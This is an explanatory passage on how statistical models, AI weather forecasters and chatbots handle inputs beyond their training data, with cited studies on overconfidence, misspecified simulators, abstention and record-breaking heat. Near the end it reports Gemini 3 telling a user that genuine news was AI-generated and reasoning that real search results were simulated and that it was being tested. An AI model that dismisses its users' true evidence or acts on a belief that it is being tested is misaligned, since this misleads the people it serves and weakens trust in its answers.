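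The theorem is therefore most relevant to raw measurements with no upper limit, such as a payment of a billion dollars or a broken sensor's reading of 9,999. The drift is more relevant to photographs and text, where the values stay in their usual range but the patterns are new. Even there the drift may be slight, as with the 80% average confidence on house numbers. Neither result covers an unfamiliar input that strongly activates familiar features. Such an input need not be far from the training data or produce a weak signal. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, unfamiliar dogs produced almost the same features as cats, so a network can classify such a dog as a cat.

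Training can reduce the overconfidence without removing its cause. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers and from 100% to 11% on altered noise, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. Average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of objects. The network could still reach 99.9% confidence on noise, but the median factor by which the noise had to be scaled up rose from 8 to 45.

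### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a posterior for its weights, and an ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks.

Averaging predictions over several possible models can keep the result from approaching certainty far along a ray. Suppose the greenhouse owner had to learn the classifier's slope from a few labelled readings, and the posterior for the slope is a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. As the reading rises, the classifier becomes certain of 22 if the slope is positive and of 20 if it is negative. The average probability of 22 therefore approaches 97.7%, the probability that the slope is positive. In an ensemble of five networks, the average probability of the leading class approaches the share of networks that favour it, which is 80% if four of the five agree.

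This limit can still be very close to 100%. With a hundred times as many readings from the same two settings, the standard deviation of the slope would fall to about 0.1, and the probability of a negative slope would be negligible. A reading of 9,999 would then again produce near certainty.

A strange input does not widen the posterior over the weights. A classifier models the label given the image, so an image without a label provides no evidence about the weights. Uncertainty about the weights affects a prediction only if the prediction depends on the uncertain weights. If a corner pixel was black in every training image, the data never constrained the weight attached to it, and networks that are plausible under the posterior will give different predictions when that pixel is lit. Their predictions will be similar if the new image uses only combinations of features that the training data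 constrained, however odd the image looks to a person.

Fading features can even make the uncertainty shrink. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, they contribute a variance to each score of

φᵀ Σ φ

where φ is the list of features and Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. When an unfamiliar input's features are a tenth of their usual length in the same direction, this variance is a hundredth of its usual size. A network that predicts temperatures could then return to the average temperature with a narrower error range than it gives for familiar inputs.

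### Networks that return a posterior

Some networks perform the Bayesian update themselves. Epidemiologists, for instance, can simulate an outbreak for any infection rate, but often cannot calculate the likelihood of the reported cases, because they would have to add up every possible history of unseen infections. *Neural posterior estimation* avoids this calculation:

1. Draw parameter values θ from the prior.
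2. Run the simulator with those values to produce a dataset x.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and train a network q(θ | x) to minimise the average of −log q(θ | x), the surprisal of the true parameters given the simulated data.
4. Give the network the real data, and it returns an approximate posterior in one pass.

Researchers call this *amortised* inference because they train the network once and can then analyse any number of datasets with little further computation. But the average in step 3 includes only simulated data, so if the simulator almost never produces anything like the real dataset, training barely constrains the network's answer for it.

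When the likelihood is available, the standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from the posterior by repeatedly calculating the likelihood. If the model is wrong, MCMC still gives the posterior that follows from the model, and with enough data this settles on the parameter values that bring the model closest to the process that produced the data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, warns that the network's answer may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

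*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) shows this with a simple problem. A simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a standard deviation of 1, then reports their average and standard deviation. The "real" data had extra noise, which raised the true standard deviation to about 2.2 at the highest level shown. In simulated datasets, the reported standard deviation is rarely more than 0.2 away from 1, so 2.2 is about 17 standard deviations too high.

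The correct posterior under the model, which is easy to find, is centred very close to the average and has a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the reported spread. This is too narrow for the noisier data, whose average varies by about 0.22. Cannon and colleagues tried neural posterior estimation and two related methods, which learn the likelihood or a ratio of probabilities. All three matched the correct posterior on ordinary data. With the extra noise, all three did much worse than it and were badly wrong in different ways, and the posteriors from two of them did not overlap at all. Retraining with other random seeds changed the errors unpredictably, so nobody could correct for them in advance.

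A larger comparison covered three problems, with 50 datasets for each and five levels of mismatch. As the mismatch grew, the networks' posteriors generally became overconfident and more erratic. One problem used a model of market returns that already had heavy tails and changing volatility. Even so, when 16 consecutive returns out of 100 were multiplied by factors of 5 to 20, every method gave unsatisfactory results at some level of mismatch.

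Ensembles helped in most settings but did not prevent these failures, and some were more overconfident than their average member. An older method, *approximate Bayesian computation*, uses no network. It keeps the parameters whose simulations came closest to the real data, in this case the best 1,000 out of 100,000. It was also unsatisfactory on the market returns but held up well on the other two problems.

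### How contaminated data distort the answer

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured how much contaminated data harmed a network's inferences in a model of reaction times. Psychologists use this model to infer how quickly people take in information and how much they need before deciding. The researchers replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses like those caused by a wandering mind, or both. They then compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC on the same model and contaminated data.

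| Contamination | Distance between network and MCMC posteriors | Distance between new and simulated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

Both columns use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two collections of samples are. The last column is the check that Schmitt and colleagues propose. Before inference, one part of the network compresses each dataset into a short list of summary numbers. They train this part so that the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve, then flag real data whose summaries lie too far from that curve. In this experiment, the discrepancy in the last column was larger when the posterior was further from the MCMC answer.

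The choice of summaries affects both the error and the chance of noticing it. In another test, the network had to estimate two averages. With four summary numbers, it detected a change in the spread of the data, but its estimates got worse. With two, it missed the change and its estimates were barely affected. This fits Cannon and colleagues' simple problem, where the reported standard deviation was irrelevant to the correct posterior but still distorted the networks' results.

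A correct simulator does not fully protect against such errors. Schmitt and colleagues point out that if the prior rarely generates the relevant parameter values, the training data will contain few examples of them. Exact Bayesian updating can handle a rare event if the model is correct, but a network may never have learned the right update for it. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a Category 5 hurricane, for which a network could confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak storm surge. It calls this a "silent failure" because nobody would notice the error without a separate check.

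### Checking the data before trusting the posterior

A pass on such a check can mean little when there is only one dataset. Schmitt and colleagues applied their check to a model of the COVID-19 outbreak in Germany and concluded from the reported cases of March and April 2020 that the model was well specified. In their own simulations, however, the check caught only 63% of single outbreaks from a version of the model without a "carrier" stage of infection, so a real epidemic that differed from the model by that much would have had a 37% chance of passing. Detection would have been almost certain with five outbreaks instead of one.

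In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (September 2026), Chatha, Bu and Zelner separate the check from the inference by training a second network to estimate p(x), the probability density of a whole dataset averaged over the prior. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the real one. This is a version of Box's prior predictive check, with density as the discrepancy measure. The same estimates also give Bayes factors for comparing several simulators.

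The check was tested on simulated outbreaks among 100 people, recorded at ten points in time. In the true model, people become infected and then recover. In most trials, the check failed to reject the wrong models. It did best against a model in which people never stop being infectious and one in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected, rejecting each at least 40% of the time. It almost never did better than chance against a model in which people can lose their immunity. Some of these misses are harmless, since an outbreak in which immunity fades very slowly looks the same as one in which it lasts.

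The check also has weaknesses familiar from image models. It flags only low densities, so it would miss data that are suspiciously regular, like the stuck thermometer's day of 20.0s. It also relies on a network's density estimate for a dataset unlike its training data, the kind of estimate that went wrong for house numbers. Ten numbers are much easier to model than 3,072, but Chatha and colleagues tested the density network only on simulated data, so their test cannot show whether the network is accurate further from its training data.

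When a check fails, Schmitt and colleagues suggest using a slower method, such as MCMC, for that dataset alone. This keeps most of the speed of amortised inference, though MCMC will only recover the posterior under the same faulty model.

### Making learned inference more robust

Other researchers build the possibility of error into the inference. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, put an error model between the simulator and the real data. In one version, each error is either close to zero or possibly large, so the gap between simulation and reality can account for a strange value, much as heavy-tailed noise can. The method needs MCMC for every new dataset, so it loses the speed of a single pass. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns the errors from real observations with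 unknown true parameters and keeps the inference amortised. *BayesFlow 2* describes the simpler option of adding outliers to the training simulations, which makes answers slightly less accurate on clean data.

None of these methods came with a guarantee. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, first proved that when a network learns the likelihood and the analyst updates on it in the usual way, even a tiny amount of contamination can have an unlimited effect on the posterior. Their alternative replaces the log-likelihood with a loss based on its slope, and gives each observation a weight. In the most common version, the squared weight is

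w² = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the observation's distance from the centre of the real data, in units of their spread. They estimate both in a way that outliers can't easily distort. The formula closely resembles the weights under t noise, 4 / (3 + d²). For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the squared slope grows as d², so multiplying it by w² gives a quantity that levels off at 1. They prove that an outlier's influence is then limited, although one common type of network needs weights that fall faster. In an example with 10% outliers, ordinary updating gave badly distorted estimates of scale and skewness, while their posterior stayed centred on the correct values.

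The guarantee applies only when a minority of the observations are bad. A single observation has no others to be compared with. If the simulator is wrong about the whole process, all the observations may lie close together but outside the range it can produce, and the weights will not reduce their influence. The 2025 review of diffusion-based methods concludes that no method fully deals with a structurally wrong simulator.

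### When to withhold a prediction

A system that can't correct its answer may still be able to decline to give one. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and abstaining costs 0.1. If the top label has probability p, predicting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when

1 − p > 0.1, or p < 0.9

This is *Chow's rule*, after the engineer C. K. Chow. In general, if the penalty for abstaining is c, the system should abstain when p is below 1 − c. The derivation assumes p is the true probability of being right for inputs like this one.

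Chow's rule can work well if outputs drift all the way to the base rate. With ten equally common labels, the top probability falls to about 10%, and the system abstains. A partial drift may not be enough, since many individual images of house numbers could still score above 90% when the average confidence is 80%. The drift can also lead to the wrong decision when the labels are unbalanced. If 95% of a fire alarm's training examples were labeled "no fire", the alarm would report no fire under Chow's rule whenever an unfamiliar input made its output drift to that base rate.

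Kang and colleagues used this drift towards the best constant guess to make networks abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing, so a system should abstain when its most probable label has a probability below 0.8. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action. With ten equally common labels, the best constant guess is −3.5 for every label (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to the images, the network's predictions moved towards these values and it abstained more often. On four datasets, it earned more than an ordinary classifier, by a margin that grew as the inputs became less familiar. But that classifier always chose its most probable label, so the comparison doesn't show whether having it abstain below 0.8 would have worked as well.

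Chow's rule fails when confidence grows with distance from the training data. At a reading of 30 degrees, the thermostat classifier estimates its chance of error at about one in 66 million, so it does not abstain. If the greenhouse is on fire and the thermostat is at neither setting, the classifier's answer is certainly wrong. Raising the confidence threshold to 99.99% would not help, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that every threshold below 100% eventually fails along almost any ray.

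The classifier also needs the probability u that the input comes from outside the situations it was trained on. If its answer is always wrong in those cases, its chance of being right is (1 − u) × p, and it should abstain when this is below 0.9. A rough estimate of u is enough for the reading of 30. Suppose "something else" has a prior probability of one in a thousand and would produce a reading this high only one time in a million. The joint probability is then 10⁻⁹, compared with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a reading of 30 or more under the two thermostat settings together, so u is almost 1 and the classifier should abstain. The calculation is easy because the distribution of familiar temperatures is known. For a photograph, a network would have to estimate the distribution of familiar images, and it might assign the unfamiliar picture a higher density than familiar ones.

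## Weather beyond the historical record

A statistical model can give an event a probability of exactly zero even though nobody meant to rule it out. To study each year's highest temperature, statisticians usually fit a *generalised extreme value distribution*, a family of curves that the maximum of many readings tends to follow. Each curve has a location μ, which is close to a typical year's maximum, a scale σ for the spread and a shape ξ for the tail. The probability that a year's maximum is no higher than y is

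P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

A positive shape gives a heavy tail. With a negative shape, the tail stops at a hard upper limit:

upper limit = μ − σ/ξ

If the location is 35°C, the scale 1.8 and the shape −0.3, the limit is 35 + 1.8/0.3 = 41°C. The year's maximum passes 39°C about once in 39 years, 40°C once in 390 years and 40.9°C once in 850,000 years, and it never passes 41°C. If the shape were −0.2, the limit would be 44°C, and the maximum would pass 42°C about once in 1,800 years. A modest error in the shape can therefore make a rare event look impossible.

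### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021 extreme heat struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada. The village of Lytton set a Canadian record of 49.6 degrees Celsius, and British Columbia alone had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The average reached 39.7 degrees, compared with a previous record of 34.0.

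The researchers first fitted the curve to earlier years only, as they usually did, and let its location rise with global temperature. The curve described the past very well, but its upper limit was more than four degrees below the temperature that had just been recorded. They then tried two other ways of using the event.

| Use of the 2021 heatwave | Shape | Upper limit | Return period in the climate of 2021 |
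|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | About −0.4 | 35.5 ± 1.3°C | None, because the event is impossible |
| Used only to reject curves with a limit below 39.7°C | About −0.2 | Above 39.7°C | At least 10,000 years |
| Included in the fit | −0.5 to 0 | Above 39.7°C | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

Philip and colleagues chose the last estimate, although they found none of the three fits fully satisfying. Researchers who leave an event out usually do so because they tend to study places where something extreme has just happened, so including the event makes such heat look too common. Philip and colleagues had chosen the general area because of the heat but drawn its borders according to population and terrain, so they expected only part of this bias. They also thought leaving the event out might make it look too rare.

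Including the 2021 heatwave assumes that it belongs to the same distribution as earlier ones. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, report evidence against this from Bercos-Hickey and colleagues. When that team added 2021 to the records of individual weather stations, the p-values of a goodness-of-fit test, which had generally been above 0.2, fell below 0.05 at many stations. But a single very unlucky year could also worsen the fit of a correct curve. Philip and colleagues had considered both bad luck and feedbacks that amplified the heat, and had assumed bad luck. The meteorology doesn't settle the matter either. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a strong ridge of high pressure, clear skies near the solstice and sinking air. Earlier heatwaves had similar conditions, but several of these conditions were exceptionally strong in 2021.

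Other estimates of the event's rarity differ widely. McKinnon and Simpson searched a large set of climate simulations for comparable extremes and found return periods of about 100,000 years. Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, attribute part of the apparent rarity to the arbitrary rectangular regions used in earlier studies. Thompson, Kennedy-Asser and colleagues (2022), in *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events*, compared heatwaves around the world by how far each departed from its region's normal variation and found five since 1960 that were more extreme.

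Zhang, Risser and colleagues asked whether a better model could have allowed for the heatwave without any data from 2021. When they fitted records from 438 American stations separately and accounted only for greenhouse gases, temperatures in 2021 exceeded the estimated limit at over 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Using data from nearby stations to help fit each station's curve reduced it to 10.3%, and accounting for one heatwave hitting many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. Even at those remaining stations, the temperature was within the 95% interval for the limit, so the event was impossible only if one treated the best estimate of the limit as certain. The researchers knew which event their model had to accommodate, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand.

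Weather centres predicted the heat several days ahead, as Zhang, Risser and colleagues note. An extreme-value curve is fitted only to past maxima, while a forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere. A heatwave with an annual chance of one in 1,000 can therefore be very likely once high pressure is building.

### AI forecasts of broken records

Physics-based forecasting models calculate how the atmosphere will change from equations of motion, which still apply when weather breaks historical records. AI weather models are networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They now match or beat physics-based models on standard tests with a fraction of the computation, but it was unclear how they would handle conditions outside their training data.

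In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. They defined the records as the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid square and calendar month. They found 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each square and time of day separately.

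The AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on the new records at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how far they would be broken. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

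Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, which would resemble the drift towards a constant guess in other networks. In a conference talk in May, Zhang said that AI models had also done worse than HRES on the 2021 heatwave, though they had forecast that year's North American winter storm well. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

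### Why a forecast of the average misses records

These AI models are deterministic, which means that they give a single number for each place and time. Engineers usually train them to minimise squared error. Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature Y follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5. For a forecast x,

average of (Y − x)² = 1.5² + (38 − x)²

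Suppose the temperature on a certain kind of day averages 38 degrees and has a 9% chance of breaking the local record of 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 every time. Over 100 such days, about nine would exceed 40 degrees, but this forecast would never show one. A network trained to minimize squared error can therefore predict too few records even if it has learned the distribution perfectly.

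Scoring only the days when a record fell makes such a forecast look even worse. The average temperature on those days is 40.7 degrees, so a forecast of 38 appears 2.7 degrees too low. It appears 3.6 degrees too low on days above 41 and 4.5 degrees too low on days above 42. The apparent error grows almost linearly with the margin, although the forecast never changes and has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, in any one forecast situation, selecting outcomes above a threshold makes a perfect forecast of the average look too low, and that raising the threshold never narrows the gap.

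Such a test also rewards exaggeration. Someone who forecast 40.7 degrees every day would have the smallest possible error on record days, but about four times the average squared error of the honest forecaster over all days. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. To address it, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, and HRES again performed better.

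The dilemma explains why the AI forecasts looked too low, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES looked better. HRES simulates a single future. If that were just a random draw from the bell curve around 38, its forecasts would also average 38 on record-breaking days. To do better, HRES must have predicted larger departures from normal on those days, either because it had extra information or because it generally predicts extremes more often.

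*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. The study, co-written by the critical paper's lead author, compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. The table pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat alarms that were false | Wind records missed | Wind alarms that were false |
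|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models predicted 0.4 to 0.6 times as many. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from miscalibration and found that all four models provided roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather provided slightly less.

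The ranking therefore depended on the scoring rule. HRES generally came first when only actual records counted. It came well behind at longer ranges under a rule that also counted false alarms, but that rule penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city that would rather open its cooling centres unnecessarily than be unprepared for a heatwave could reasonably prefer HRES.

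### Forecasting the whole distribution

Forecasters can avoid choosing between an average and a single possible future by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. If six of 64 members pass 40 degrees, the forecast gives a record a chance of about 9%. The Brier score tests such a probability p on every day, with or without a record:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

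where o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. In the example, an honest 9% scores 0.083 on average. Always saying 0% scores 0.091, and always saying 100% scores 0.91, so exaggeration no longer pays.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because these models learn from the same historical data. But two studies in October 2026 found that the ensembles did better than expected.

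In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested temperature forecasts for all land areas in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble whose average and spread were adjusted using its errors from earlier years. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

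| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The physics-based ensemble looks worst in the first column, which counts only records that happened. An ensemble can do well on that measure just by spreading its members widely. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 but forecast far more records than occurred. The Brier score and the last column are better evidence for the AI ensembles, which gave records about the right total probability and were better at predicting when one would occur.

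For London's heat on 19 July 2022, for example, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the physics-based members clustered at lower temperatures, and every one of them was below the actual temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, kept substantial probability near the actual temperature. For Brussels, however, the AI ensembles first predicted too much heat and corrected this only later.

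Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles up to ten days ahead on a coarser grid, also in 2022. Their main score, calculated over all days, measures errors in the part of the forecast distribution beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

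They then raised the threshold above the old record in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. Much of that advantage came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such events about eight times too often. But in the 28 cases where heat that extreme did occur, WeatherNext 2's errors were about 18% larger than those of the physics-based ensemble. For cold, all four AI ensembles had smaller tail errors than the physics-based ensemble on the extremes that occurred.

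### Weaker results for wind

The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them beat the physics-based ensemble on wind records by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of the model behind WeatherGen, did 29% worse. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 predicted wind that extreme about five times too often. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead at every forecast range and threshold up to that point.

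Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the deterministic forecasts for 2020 and found that HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models on the wind records that occurred, whichever dataset they used to define the records or measure the errors. Some of this gap may come from averaging, which smooths out sharp peaks in the wind, and from selecting only actual records. Their comparison could not separate those effects from any failure of the AI models to extrapolate.

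### Which dataset counts as the truth

Nobody measures the weather in every grid square, so these studies compared forecasts with two reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's model with a resolution of about 31 kilometres, while the analysis that HRES starts from uses a newer version at about 9 kilometres. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

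The choice of reference dataset can reverse the ranking of forecasting models. For the heat records that ERA5 showed in 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the errors of two-day forecasts against both ERA5 and the HRES analysis. Against ERA5, the typical error was 2.3 degrees for HRES and 1.4 for GraphCast. Against the HRES analysis, it was 0.9 for HRES and still 1.4 for GraphCast. GraphCast had learned from ERA5, while HRES starts from its own analysis, so each had the smaller error when measured against the dataset it was built around.

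The ensemble results also depended on which dataset was used. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis for their main results, and both of their AI ensembles start from ECMWF's operational analyses. With ERA5 instead, the AI advantage became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at midnight Greenwich time. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for their main results. With the HRES analysis instead, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one on heat that just passed the old record, though most of them did better on more extreme heat.

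Weather stations provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% half a day later. But 50% to 52% of the records were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. This gap was much smaller than the one on the grid.

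### Local records and new conditions

The main ensemble comparisons in both October studies cover only one year, 2022. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares on several days, so thousands of records may come from far fewer weather events. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, which varies smoothly and provides many examples. They did not test whether AI models can forecast unprecedented tropical cyclones or extreme rain.

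A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in a network's training data. The United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time in July 2022, but a network trained on the whole globe would have had many days that hot in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions. Conversely, the atmosphere can be unlike anything in the training data without breaking any record. Tests on local records therefore can't show how a network would handle conditions that are new everywhere.

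There is some evidence that networks rely on similar extremes in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues cite work on FourCastNet, another AI weather model, whose forecasts of tropical cyclones improved substantially when its training data included such storms. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the network and test whether it can still forecast them. Physics World reports that the team behind the critical study is now evaluating AI ensembles too. The team also suggests training networks on extremes simulated by physics-based climate models, which can generate plausible heatwaves and storms more severe than any on record.

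## Language models and surprising claims in the prompt

A weather network rarely receives inputs unlike anything in its training data, but a chatbot receives them every day. Its training text ends at a date called the *training cutoff*, and people only use it after that date. When somebody pastes in last week's news, the possible explanations are the same as for the greenhouse owner: a rare event may have happened, the report may be false, or what the model learned may be out of date.

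### True claims that chatbots rejected

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Its training data ended in 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts, from his posts, how he then showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The material was genuine, but Gemini 3 answered that it was AI-generated and listed details that supposedly gave the images away. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had left the model's web search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

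On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, an editor at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, and that ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed a couple of hours later.

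Marcus blames the design of language models, which he describes as stuck in the past. CJR points out that the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. *Wired* used a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff. Yet two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, and nobody is likely to have retrained the model in that time. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so automatic routing software decides which questions need it. CJR says this software made the wrong choice the first time. That seems to be what went wrong that day, since the rival chatbots also had cutoffs, but the cutoff explains why ChatGPT's answer was so wrong without a search.

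Perplexity's reply also treated a lack of reports as evidence, which is reasonable only after searching for them. News organisations had already published the story by the time it replied.

### Why present-day news looks like fiction

A network trained on text up to the end of 2024 has probably seen some text that treats 2025 as the present, but this came from novels, forecasts, imaginary scenarios and typing errors. In its training data, text that describes later events as having already happened is never accurate news. A network that learns this pattern will be wrong to apply it to prompts, because all its users will be living after the cutoff.

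Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-million probability that it is already November 2025, and a one-in-a-thousand probability that it is 2024 and the user has forged some articles. Both explanations predict the articles equally well, so the model should still consider forgery a thousand times as probable, even if it really is November 2025. More articles from the same user would not help, just as more card guesses under the same conditions could not establish Mrs Stewart's telepathy.

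Now suppose the model accounts for being used only after its cutoff, and starts with a 99% probability that the year is 2025. The probability that it is some other year and the articles are forged is then 1% times one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. The same articles are now about 100,000 times as likely to be genuine as forged.

Web search helps because the user does not control the results. If it were 2024, a working search engine would almost never return pages from 2025. If the probability of that is one in 100,000, even the model with the bad prior should now assign the truth a hundred times the probability it assigns to forgery.

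As with the thermometers, this fails if one cause could explain both readings. In early 2026, people who read the reasoning that Gemini 3 produces before answering still found doubts about the date with search turned on. When one user asked who led the US Department of War, the final answer was correct, but the reasoning labelled genuine news pages from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. In other cases it labelled real search results as simulated and included the conclusion that the model was being tested. A test designer could fake the user's message, the search results and the clock together. If this explanation starts with a probability of one in 10,000, it ends up a hundred times as probable as the truth, and search results can't reduce it. Developers can state the date in the model's instructions, but in one of these exchanges the reasoning treated the stated date as more evidence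 of a test.

In April 2025, a programmer wrote on Google's developer forum that the reasoning of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5, had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine (*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*).

Chatbots can also repeat an old fact alongside the new one that contradicts it. Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes a test by the BBC and 22 other public broadcasters in which three chatbots named Francis as the current pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. One of them, Microsoft's Copilot, gave the correct date of Francis's death in the same answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers, but also some that presented outdated information as current. For example, DeepSeek named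 Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right or out of date.

### False claims that chatbots accepted

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of accepting false claims. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. ChatGPT and Google's AI soon repeated it. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims.

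Results were better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. On average, chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

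In those correct answers, as in the wrong ones about Maduro, the chatbot told the user that the event had not happened and blamed misinformation. Chatbots that accepted surprising premises more readily would make fewer mistakes like those about Maduro but more in cases like the monastery. Making chatbots more suspicious would have the opposite effect.

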